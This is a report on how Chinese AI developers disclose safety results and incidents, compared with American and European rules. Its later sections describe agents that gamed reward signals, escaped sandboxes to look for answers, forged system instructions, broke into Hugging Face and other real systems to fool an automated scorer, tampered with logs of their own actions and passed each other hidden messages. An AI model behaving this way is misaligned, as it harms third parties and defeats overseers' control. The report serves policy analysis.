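In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published a count limited to Chinese developers and safety results. Eduardo Baptista described it for Reuters in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Seven of the nine were absent from the Stanford scores, so this count covers much more of the Chinese industry.

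SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the models, or 3.6%. For nine of those, or 1.1% of all the models, the result was public by the day of release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

These figures leave 13 models unaccounted for, only 1.5% of the total. Neither Baptista nor the other press accounts explain the gap. The developers may have mentioned safety in general terms without giving a result.

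Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method most fully. SemiAnalysis collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, licence and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results specific to each model, counting any figure or substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

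Under SemiAnalysis's rules, a general assurance did not count toward the 31. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety, carries out test attacks on them and is building internal systems to manage risk, but the document does not show how any one model performed.

The firm also calculated percentages for each company but warned against reading them as a safety ranking, because companies name and number their versions differently. The press accounts omit those percentages, so readers of those accounts can't tell whether the 31 results are spread across the nine companies or come mostly from one or two.

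### How counting every version changes the percentage

SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, which lowers the percentage. For example, Alibaba released Qwen 3 in eight sizes. If it had tested only the largest for safety and published the result, one release in eight would have a result, or 12.5%. Counting Qwen 3 as a single model would raise the figure to 100%.

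The rule is still reasonable. Alibaba made six of the eight sizes by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A smaller model trained this way may not refuse everything the larger one refuses, and smaller models are the easiest to download and run on an ordinary computer.

The rule doesn't explain most of the low figure either. If the 857 releases came in families of five on average, there would be about 171 families. Even if each of the 31 results came from a different family, only 18% of families would have one. For half of them to have a result, families would have to average about 14 releases.

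The percentage also depends on the starting date, because a model from 2021 counts as much as a flagship from 2026. Developers began to publish safety frameworks only in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with such a policy, none of them Chinese. A percentage for 2026 alone would better reflect current practice.

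SemiAnalysis also found, according to The Indian Express, that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests for all three main dangers: cyberattack, biological harm and loss of control. Moonshot's later hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro cover only cyberattack. The SemiAnalysis finding doesn't depend on how anyone counts versions, and it is more useful than the 3.6% figure to a government that wants to know what a Chinese flagship model can do.

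The timing of the results matters most for open-weight models. Twenty-two of the 31 results became public only after release, when people could already have copied the weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 without clearly stating whether it had tested the model for safety. The article judged that V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but argued that developers need to test open-weight models before release because they can't take them back.

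### What the count can't establish

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Baptista notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major launches, which is much less precise than a percentage. American companies also release small and specialised versions of their models. Applying the same rules to them would probably give a figure well above 3.6% and well below 100%, but nobody can measure the difference without doing the count.

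The closest thing to a common measure is the Stanford indicator for publishing risk results at release, which applies to one flagship model per company. Neither of the two Chinese developers met it. Among the five American developers that the AI Safety Index also grades, OpenAI and Anthropic met it, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. On this measure, the main difference is between two American companies and all other developers of comparable size.

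The count also doesn't measure how much testing Chinese companies do, as SemiAnalysis itself says, and it certainly misses some tests that weren't reported in a form it could count. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. But it anonymized most of the results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out, so readers can't tell which models had the serious weaknesses it found.

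According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing's binding rules don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

### Qwen 3 beside Claude 4

Chinese developers usually publish a technical report as their main document, explaining to other engineers how they built the model and how well it performs. American system cards have a different purpose, and the two kinds of document overlap less than one might expect.

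The table compares what Alibaba published about Qwen 3 with what Anthropic published about Claude 4. Both were flagship models in May 2025 and have since been replaced. The table uses Wan and colleagues' scoring, so "yes" means that the company disclosed enough to earn the point. They searched all of each company's public documents, so Alibaba gets credit for anything it published outside its technical report.

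| Heading | Qwen 3 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | Yes | No |
| Results of capability tests | Yes | Yes |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | No | No |
| List of risks considered | No | Yes |
| Results of risk tests at release | No | Yes |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | No | Yes |
| Terms on which outsiders tested before release | No | No |
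| List of safeguards | No | Yes |
| Measured effect of the safeguards | No | Yes |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | No | No |
| Protection of the weights against theft | No | Yes |

Alibaba's technical report would greatly help someone build a similar model. It describes three stages of initial training on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by several rounds of further training. Alibaba also published the full configuration of the largest version. Anthropic gave no comparable account of Claude 4. Its documents are more useful for judging how dangerous the model is.

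Alibaba's engineers measured their model's mathematical ability on 60 competition questions, running each one 64 times to reduce the effect of luck. They also reported results for general knowledge, coding, writing and dozens of languages. The Stanford team found no risk figures, not even a refusal rate for harmful requests. The engineers clearly know how to test a model thoroughly, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Alibaba either did not think such tests were worth running or did not think the results were worth publishing.

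The last row of the table is a little unfair to Alibaba, since there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. Anthropic published far more safety results than Alibaba, but readers mostly have to take them on trust because it falls short in two other rows. It didn't publish what an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests, or enough about the terms on which outsiders had tested the model before release. Of the 13 companies, only IBM published a risk test that others could repeat.

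DeepSeek has published at least one result that reflects badly on it. According to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the company's technical papers show that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem. Presumably that system runs on DeepSeek's own service, in which case people who download the weights would have to build their own.

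Z.ai's documents have different gaps. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and noted that the developer had reported no results of its own on agent security. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, and it may obey instructions that somebody has hidden in a message or document. Z.ai may have tested for this privately, but a company deciding whether to connect GLM-5.2 to its staff's email would have had no figures from the developer.

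### What Chinese developers report about cheating models

Chinese developers write most candidly in their technical reports about problems that interfere with training. The main one is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a model to play a boat-racing game, with the game's points as the reward. The model learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without ever finishing the race.

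For his newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, read the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026. He found that all the developers were struggling with reward hacking, as OpenAI and Anthropic are. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that no patch could remove it, because it is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". In other words, what a developer measures will always differ slightly from what it wants, and a model trained for long enough will exploit the difference.

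Agents can cheat in ways that do more harm than cheating in a game. Developers usually train them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the rest of a computer system and the internet. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported that their agents had used whatever network access the sandbox allowed to look for answers elsewhere, including on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early testing, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

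DeepSeek disclosed the most. It reported that its model had found another way to reach GitHub after being denied access, had tried to forge official system instructions, and had brought down internal systems. Such incidents are embarrassing for a developer to publish, and nobody could have discovered them by downloading the weights. Knowing about them would help other companies design better sandboxes.

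In late September, Alibaba's AI business group compared how often Qwen3.8 and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai tried to leave a sandbox to get answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried most often, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, so the study doesn't show whether the models could get out. Alibaba stood to benefit from a result that made a competitor look worse, though it also reported its own model's attempts.

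Other developers were more selective. MiniMax wrote about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbots designed to seem realistic, but did not say whether its agents had tried to leave a sandbox. Moonshot described the crashes but did not mention that Kimi K3 tended to look for answers online. The American startup Frontier Security found that tendency in August, when it tested the model in a badly configured sandbox and the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot may not have seen this behaviour in its own tests, or may have seen it and left it out.

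Colville found no Chinese paper in which a developer admits that a model broke out of a properly configured sandbox or caused a security incident on someone else's systems, and he says no outside evaluator has produced evidence of such a case. That is mildly reassuring about the models, but engineers write technical papers when a model is ready to launch and choose what to include, so a serious incident could easily happen without appearing in one.

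## Who is told when something goes wrong

When an incident happens, the developer's next technical paper may be a long way off, but someone outside the company, such as the owner of a system that an agent has entered, may need to know within hours. In 2026 two American developers disclosed several incidents of this kind, and the dates show who learned what and when. Nobody has publicly reported a comparable Chinese case, so the evidence for China comes mostly from the rules on whom a company must tell.

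### Three American cases

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
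|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the Anthropic incidents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | OpenAI staff see an agent using the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 18 June | OpenAI agent enters the Medicare website | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public; Hugging Face also reports it to law enforcement |
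| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents and announces it | Hugging Face and the public |
| 24 July | Anthropic finishes identifying its three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic sends out notices | Its testing partner and two of the three organisations |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that its agents also used accounts on four other services | The public |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | The public |
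| August | OpenAI reportedly finds the Medicare access | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish another | The public |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the Medicare website | Services Australia |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports the access | Australia's cyber security centre |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | The public |

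### Hugging Face spoke first

The public first heard of the July intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had accessed some of its internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face didn't know which model was used in the attack, or whether that model was closed or open-weight.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later one of OpenAI's security alerts went off, and on 20 July its staff traced the intrusion to agents they had been testing. OpenAI publicly admitted this five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies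 say*.

If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intrusion, OpenAI's alert might still have led to its discovery, but the public would have depended entirely on OpenAI to announce it.

### What OpenAI added later

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies connected, but didn't say when its own staff had noticed it. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI didn't notice until after somebody had notified the FBI. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) draws on a presentation OpenAI gave in August. By his account, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some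 credentials and was told they already had been.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that pressure for a fuller account had begun within days. OpenAI added seven short points on 28 July. It said the more capable of the models involved was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and it disclosed the four accounts on other services. It also mentioned "a few accounts" that its models had accessed during other evaluations, but did not name the services.

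The full report came out on 26 August. In the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent use the internet without permission. The team had also seen agents leaving each other messages, which they weren't supposed to do. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand the significance of those messages. They restored the system and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made these missed warnings its headline. A rule requiring OpenAI to report to outsiders would have done little good in May, because the people inside OpenAI who could have acted on the information didn't have it either.

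OpenAI's 37-page document still leaves out some information. Forlini points out that it is almost all text, whereas the report Hugging Face published four weeks earlier included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, and it didn't respond when she asked about them.

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the evidence. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They took no payment from OpenAI and stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

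In the first public account, in July, OpenAI said the agents broke in to get the answers to a test. The investigators later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A developer that wants to prevent a repeat needs the corrected account, because hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

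OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own inquiry (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but they have to take OpenAI's word for what its staff knew in May and June.

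### Anthropic looks through its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether something similar had happened in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems from a test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments.

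Three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations. It published its account three days later. This was quick, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published. Without the review, the organisations might never have found out.

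The account contains details that embarrass Anthropic. In the most serious incident, the model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic also argued that its incidents were mainly operational mistakes and differed in important ways from OpenAI's. Outsiders couldn't judge that argument well at the time because Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations. It promised to release one transcript and said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

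In its account, Anthropic listed the organisations it had told, including the operators of a public software registry that one of its models had misused. It didn't mention any government agency, though it may have briefed one privately.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

Notification was slowest in the Medicare case. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agent was researching public medical spending on 18 June when it got around the website's restrictions. OpenAI told Services Australia 84 days later, in an email to the agency's public mailbox. Albanese called the delay "way too long" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

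OpenAI can't report a problem before discovering it, so the date of discovery matters. the-geek.ru's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства* puts it in August, during a review of how OpenAI's models had behaved. A Russian technology site is weak evidence for such an important date. If it is right, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to report what it knew, compared with about a day for Hugging Face.

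The email had gone to a general mailbox, where it was easy to overlook, and it then moved slowly through the Australian government. Services Australia took five days to alert the national cyber security centre, and the prime minister's office did not hear until the following weekend. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra, based on officials' emails and texts.

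The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But it also said its models had been active on several other Australian government websites and services while looking for answers. The public learned about this from a foreign prime minister, two months after OpenAI had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services.

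### What Chinese companies must report

China's general rule for cybersecurity incidents requires much faster reporting than anything that applied to the American cases. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to network operators, which Chinese law defines as anyone who owns or runs a network or provides services over one, and this includes every Chinese AI developer.

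The measures divide incidents into four grades, and the urgent deadlines apply to the top three. An incident reaches the third grade if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

An ordinary company must report such an incident to its provincial cyberspace administration within four hours of discovering it. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to tell the police and the agency that oversees their industry. Provincial officials must report the most serious cases to the national regulator. The company must also give the authorities a full account of the incident's causes and the lessons learned within 30 days of dealing with it.

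As Colville notes, the measures don't require the company to tell the public. (Under a separate law, companies generally have to notify people whose personal data has leaked.)

The measures fit hacked companies better than companies whose AI agents do the hacking. A Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face would clearly have suffered an incident. The agents' developer would have to report serious damage to its own network, but the measures do not clearly require it to report what its agents did to someone else's. The thresholds would also exclude smaller cases. Anthropic's worst incident involved several hundred rows of data, far less than data on a million people, so a Chinese developer with a similar incident might not face the four-hour deadline.

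Officials who receive a report may also struggle to act on it. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China divides oversight of AI among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the most experienced experts work at private research institutes, which can't force a company to show them its records.

### Vulnerabilities and Z.ai's ledger

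China has separate rules for software vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Other people who find a flaw may report it to the ministry, but they normally can't publish the details before the maker has a fix. They also can't share information about an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the maker.

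Suppose a model at a Beijing company finds a flaw in an American database program. The company is allowed to warn the American maker, but not the American government or a foreign AI developer that uses the program. The custom in the United States is also to tell the maker first. OpenAI did so when its agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. But American law doesn't generally require the maker to tell the government within two days, or forbid the finder from warning people abroad.

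The Chinese rules were written for conventional hardware and software, so a jailbreak may not count as a flaw in a network product.

Z.ai briefly offered more than the rules required. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), it also opened a public list of vulnerabilities the model had found. The list had 2,436 entries at launch, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai later took the list down and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

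Colville concludes that even a Chinese developer that wants to disclose information can do so only while the government allows it. He may well be right, but he cites no order to remove the list. Z.ai had said that it listed only vulnerabilities that were already public. If so, the ban on early publication would not obviously apply. The company may have removed the list out of caution, or officials may have privately asked it to.

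Whatever the reason, outsiders lost a way to check Z.ai's claims about its model. A long list of findings can contain few serious ones. As noze points out, researchers behind a well-known hacking benchmark started with 759 program crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. With the ledger, security experts could have sorted GLM-5.3's findings the same way. State databases may eventually include the same flaws, but a reader would have to work out which ones the model had found.

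### American state and European duties

No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Lee and Hedlin describe two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, as stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't require them to notify regulators either. Individual states and the European Union do impose some reporting duties.

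| Law | In effect from | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If death or serious injury is imminent, 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| New York: RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
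| European Union: AI Act, article 55 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". The code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's law covers fewer incidents than its title suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, but the agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion.

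California exempts the incident reports it receives from public records requests and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Under both American and Chinese law, incident reports go to officials and companies decide whether to disclose most incidents publicly, so the two systems are more alike than the summer's headlines suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic published far more than the law required.

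The European duty to report depends on where a company offers its model. A Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the European Union must send the AI Office the same report as an American one, even if the model is open-weight. Companies that follow the code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less certain how the duty applies to an internal prototype such as OpenAI's, which the company never put on the market.

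### The same incident in two countries

In a hypothetical case, a developer in California and another in Hangzhou are each testing a new model. On Monday, each model's agents break into a hosting company in the developer's own country and disable part of its service and part of the developer's own network. Each hosting company notices on Tuesday but can't tell who did it. On Wednesday, each developer traces the attack to its own agents. Nobody is hurt, but each company loses more than 5 million yuan. The table shows what each recipient would probably know by the following Monday.

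| Recipient | Developer in California | Developer in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whatever either company chooses to publish | Probably nothing, unless a company or the authorities decide to publish |
| Its own government | The police know of the break-in if the hosting company reported it. Officials may not yet know who was responsible | Provincial officials have the hosting company's report from Tuesday and probably the developer's from Wednesday |
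| Other developers | What the public knows, plus any private warning | Any private or official warning |
| Foreign governments | What the public knows. The EU may have a report if the developer offers the model there | The EU may have a report on the same condition. Others probably know nothing |

The Chinese government would know the most and would have learned it soonest. Everyone else would probably know more about the Californian incident, but only because American companies have recently chosen to publish. If the Californian developer and the hosting company both kept quiet, the public would know no more than in the Chinese case, and the American government might know less than the Chinese government. An incident channel between the two governments could carry only what each had learned from its own companies.

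The answers change if the Hangzhou agents attack a hosting company in France. The French company could publish what happened and tell its own authorities, but like Hugging Face in July, it might not know whose agents had attacked it.

The example also assumes that the developer finds out within two days. OpenAI took about nine, counting from 11 July. A week after the attack began, the public knew that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, but nobody, including OpenAI, had established whose it was. The Chinese four-hour deadline would not have made OpenAI report any sooner, because it starts only at discovery.

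### No known Chinese counterpart

No Chinese developer has publicly admitted that its agents broke into another organisation's systems during training or testing, and no victim has publicly traced such a break-in to a Chinese developer. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such break-in has happened. Anthropic's incidents stayed hidden for up to three months, and two of the affected organisations learned of them from Anthropic. The Medicare access took 97 days to become public, even in a country with a free press. A Chinese incident from the same summer could easily still be secret, particularly if the victim was also Chinese and reported it only to the authorities.

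The absence is better evidence that there was no large, noisy attack on a foreign company. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days and published what it knew before anyone had identified them, and other foreign victims might do the same. But a victim can discover that an AI agent attacked it without learning which company was running the agent, as Hugging Face did until OpenAI told it.

Chinese developers may also have less to report. OpenAI's intrusion came mainly from agents that it had allowed to reason at great length about tasks that may have been impossible, which takes a lot of computing power. A developer that lacks the computing power for such tests is less likely to have this kind of accident. But Chinese developers have described agents that looked for ways around network restrictions and crashed internal systems, and OpenAI's staff had seen similar behaviour before July.

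## Why developers withhold safety information

Developers seldom explain why they don't disclose a test result or an incident. Officials, researchers and people in the industry have suggested several reasons. Most of these concern Chinese companies, but some apply equally to American and European ones.

| Suggested reason | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Chinese law requires reports to officials, not publication | Text of the rules |
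| Chinese companies make their safety promises at home | Text of two sets of pledges; the effect on disclosure is inference |
| Rivalry with the United States makes admissions costly | Inference from accusations and restrictions that are on record |
| Trade secrets and fear of lawsuits | Mostly inference |
| Safety teams are small, or nobody ran the tests | Z.ai's own statements and remarks by unnamed people in the Chinese industry; otherwise inference |
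| Answering brings little reward | Inference from grades and press coverage |

Z.ai has given the most direct explanation of any Chinese developer. In its survey answers, it said it keeps its plan for controlling advanced AI internal because the solutions remain uncertain. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have described some of their safety work, but they don't seem to have said publicly why they leave results out.

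### Reports to officials

Since 2023, companies in China have had to file every public-facing AI model with regulators before launch, according to Qian, in *China’s AI Landscape*. The Cyberspace Administration, which also receives incident reports, runs the system. It relies on two procedures, registration of the algorithm and a security assessment, as Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, explains. (Bit Wise is the pen name of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in 2024.)

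Registration began in March 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Within ten working days of launching a service that could sway public opinion, a company had to file its name, the type of service and algorithm, and a report assessing its own algorithm. It also had to file, as a separate item, the content it intended to make public.

Scholars disagree about how much power registration gives officials. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely register their security assessments with local offices of the Cyberspace Administration. Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which makes registration work more like a licence. Bit Wise reports that the procedures are poorly formalised and constantly changing, so Zhang and Sheehan may each be right about different cases.

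This disagreement affects how to interpret a company's silence. If registration works like a licence, a developer has a strong reason to show officials its test results before launch, but no legal reason to publish them. If registration is a formality, officials may know little more than the public.

The registry is also not detailed enough to show what officials know about a particular model. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records, updated through November 2025, and found that they track families of models rather than individual versions. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and model updates generally do not appear.

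Chinese regulators also want different information than foreign safety researchers do. They designed the registry to monitor AI's effect on public discourse and social stability. In July 2026, people close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts from an AI conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026). A company's file with the Cyberspace Administration could therefore cover politically sensitive answers in detail and contain nothing about biological weapons.

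### The September 2026 framework

A newer official document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), does cover the dangers that foreign researchers worry about. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it on 14 September 2026. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and had published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

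TC260 warns that a model may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation in order to finish a task. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The committee adds that some models, trying to improve their scores, have exploited faults in a test environment to break out and enter real systems. This closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, although the committee names no company.

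In the framework, TC260 also criticizes secrecy, but only in closed models. It writes that their developers design the safety mechanisms alone and that outsiders can hardly audit the result. It criticizes open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy. Both criticisms are fair. But a developer who read only this passage might conclude that releasing a model's weights is open enough, even if its test results remain unpublished.

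China's AI Security Governance Framework does not require developers to share safety information. SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, The Indian Express reports. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* described the 2024 version as non-binding guidance. China's foreign ministry presented the new version as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

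A future Chinese standard could require developers to publish test results for models in the highest risk grades. TC260's framework grades risk by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale of deployment. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the framework has five grades and gains force by shaping national standards, which shape the industry rules that companies apply.

### Divided supervision

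No single Chinese agency appears to collect all safety information about a model. The Cyberspace Administration handles registration and cybersecurity incidents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology receives vulnerability reports and oversees CAICT, the institute that tested 15 Chinese models in 2025. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a platform to supervise AI safety and for regular guidance on preventing risks, according to etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026).

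China also has the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the British and American government institutes that test models. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association was a network of existing institutions that mainly represented China abroad. The association did not appear to have the structure to test advanced models itself.

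Graylin and colleagues judged that the Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closer to having the technical skill, but they saw little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so other developers have a commercial reason not to volunteer theirs.

Chinese developers can also submit to tests by CAICT. ChinAI reports that in 2026 the institute invited companies to register for assessments in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. CAICT's record is a reason not to expect too much from these assessments. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that CAICT's April 2024 benchmark included a model's "appeal for power", but its update for early 2025 reported only hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact.

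American officials also receive results that the public never sees. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The White House discussed a framework for assessing cyber risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The accord that leading companies signed in September doesn't require them to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Confidential reporting is therefore common to both countries, but the leading American developers, unlike their Chinese counterparts, also publish system cards.

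### Promises made at home

Another suggestion is that Chinese developers do make safety promises, but to a Chinese audience. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed similar pledges, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

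| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed at launch | 16, including one from China | 17, all from China |
| Who promoted them | British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Test attacks to find severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness to governments and the public about a model's risks | Yes | Yes |
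| Limits on dangerous capabilities, with steps to take at each limit | Yes, the central element | No |
| Security of data and critical infrastructure | Less comprehensive | More comprehensive |
| A specific promise about open-source projects | No | Yes |

Chinese companies also promised openness in their pledges, so the terms of those pledges can't explain why the companies publish so little safety information. A developer that took its promise seriously would publish more.

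The missing limits make compliance harder to check. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework, and outsiders can see whether it exists. A promise to be open about a model's capabilities and limitations is vaguer, and a company might claim to have kept it by publishing a page of benchmark scores. Singer suggests that limits may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it welcomed AI. No signatory has confirmed this inference.

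Companies had some reason to take the Chinese pledges seriously. Working groups of the same alliance drew up recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

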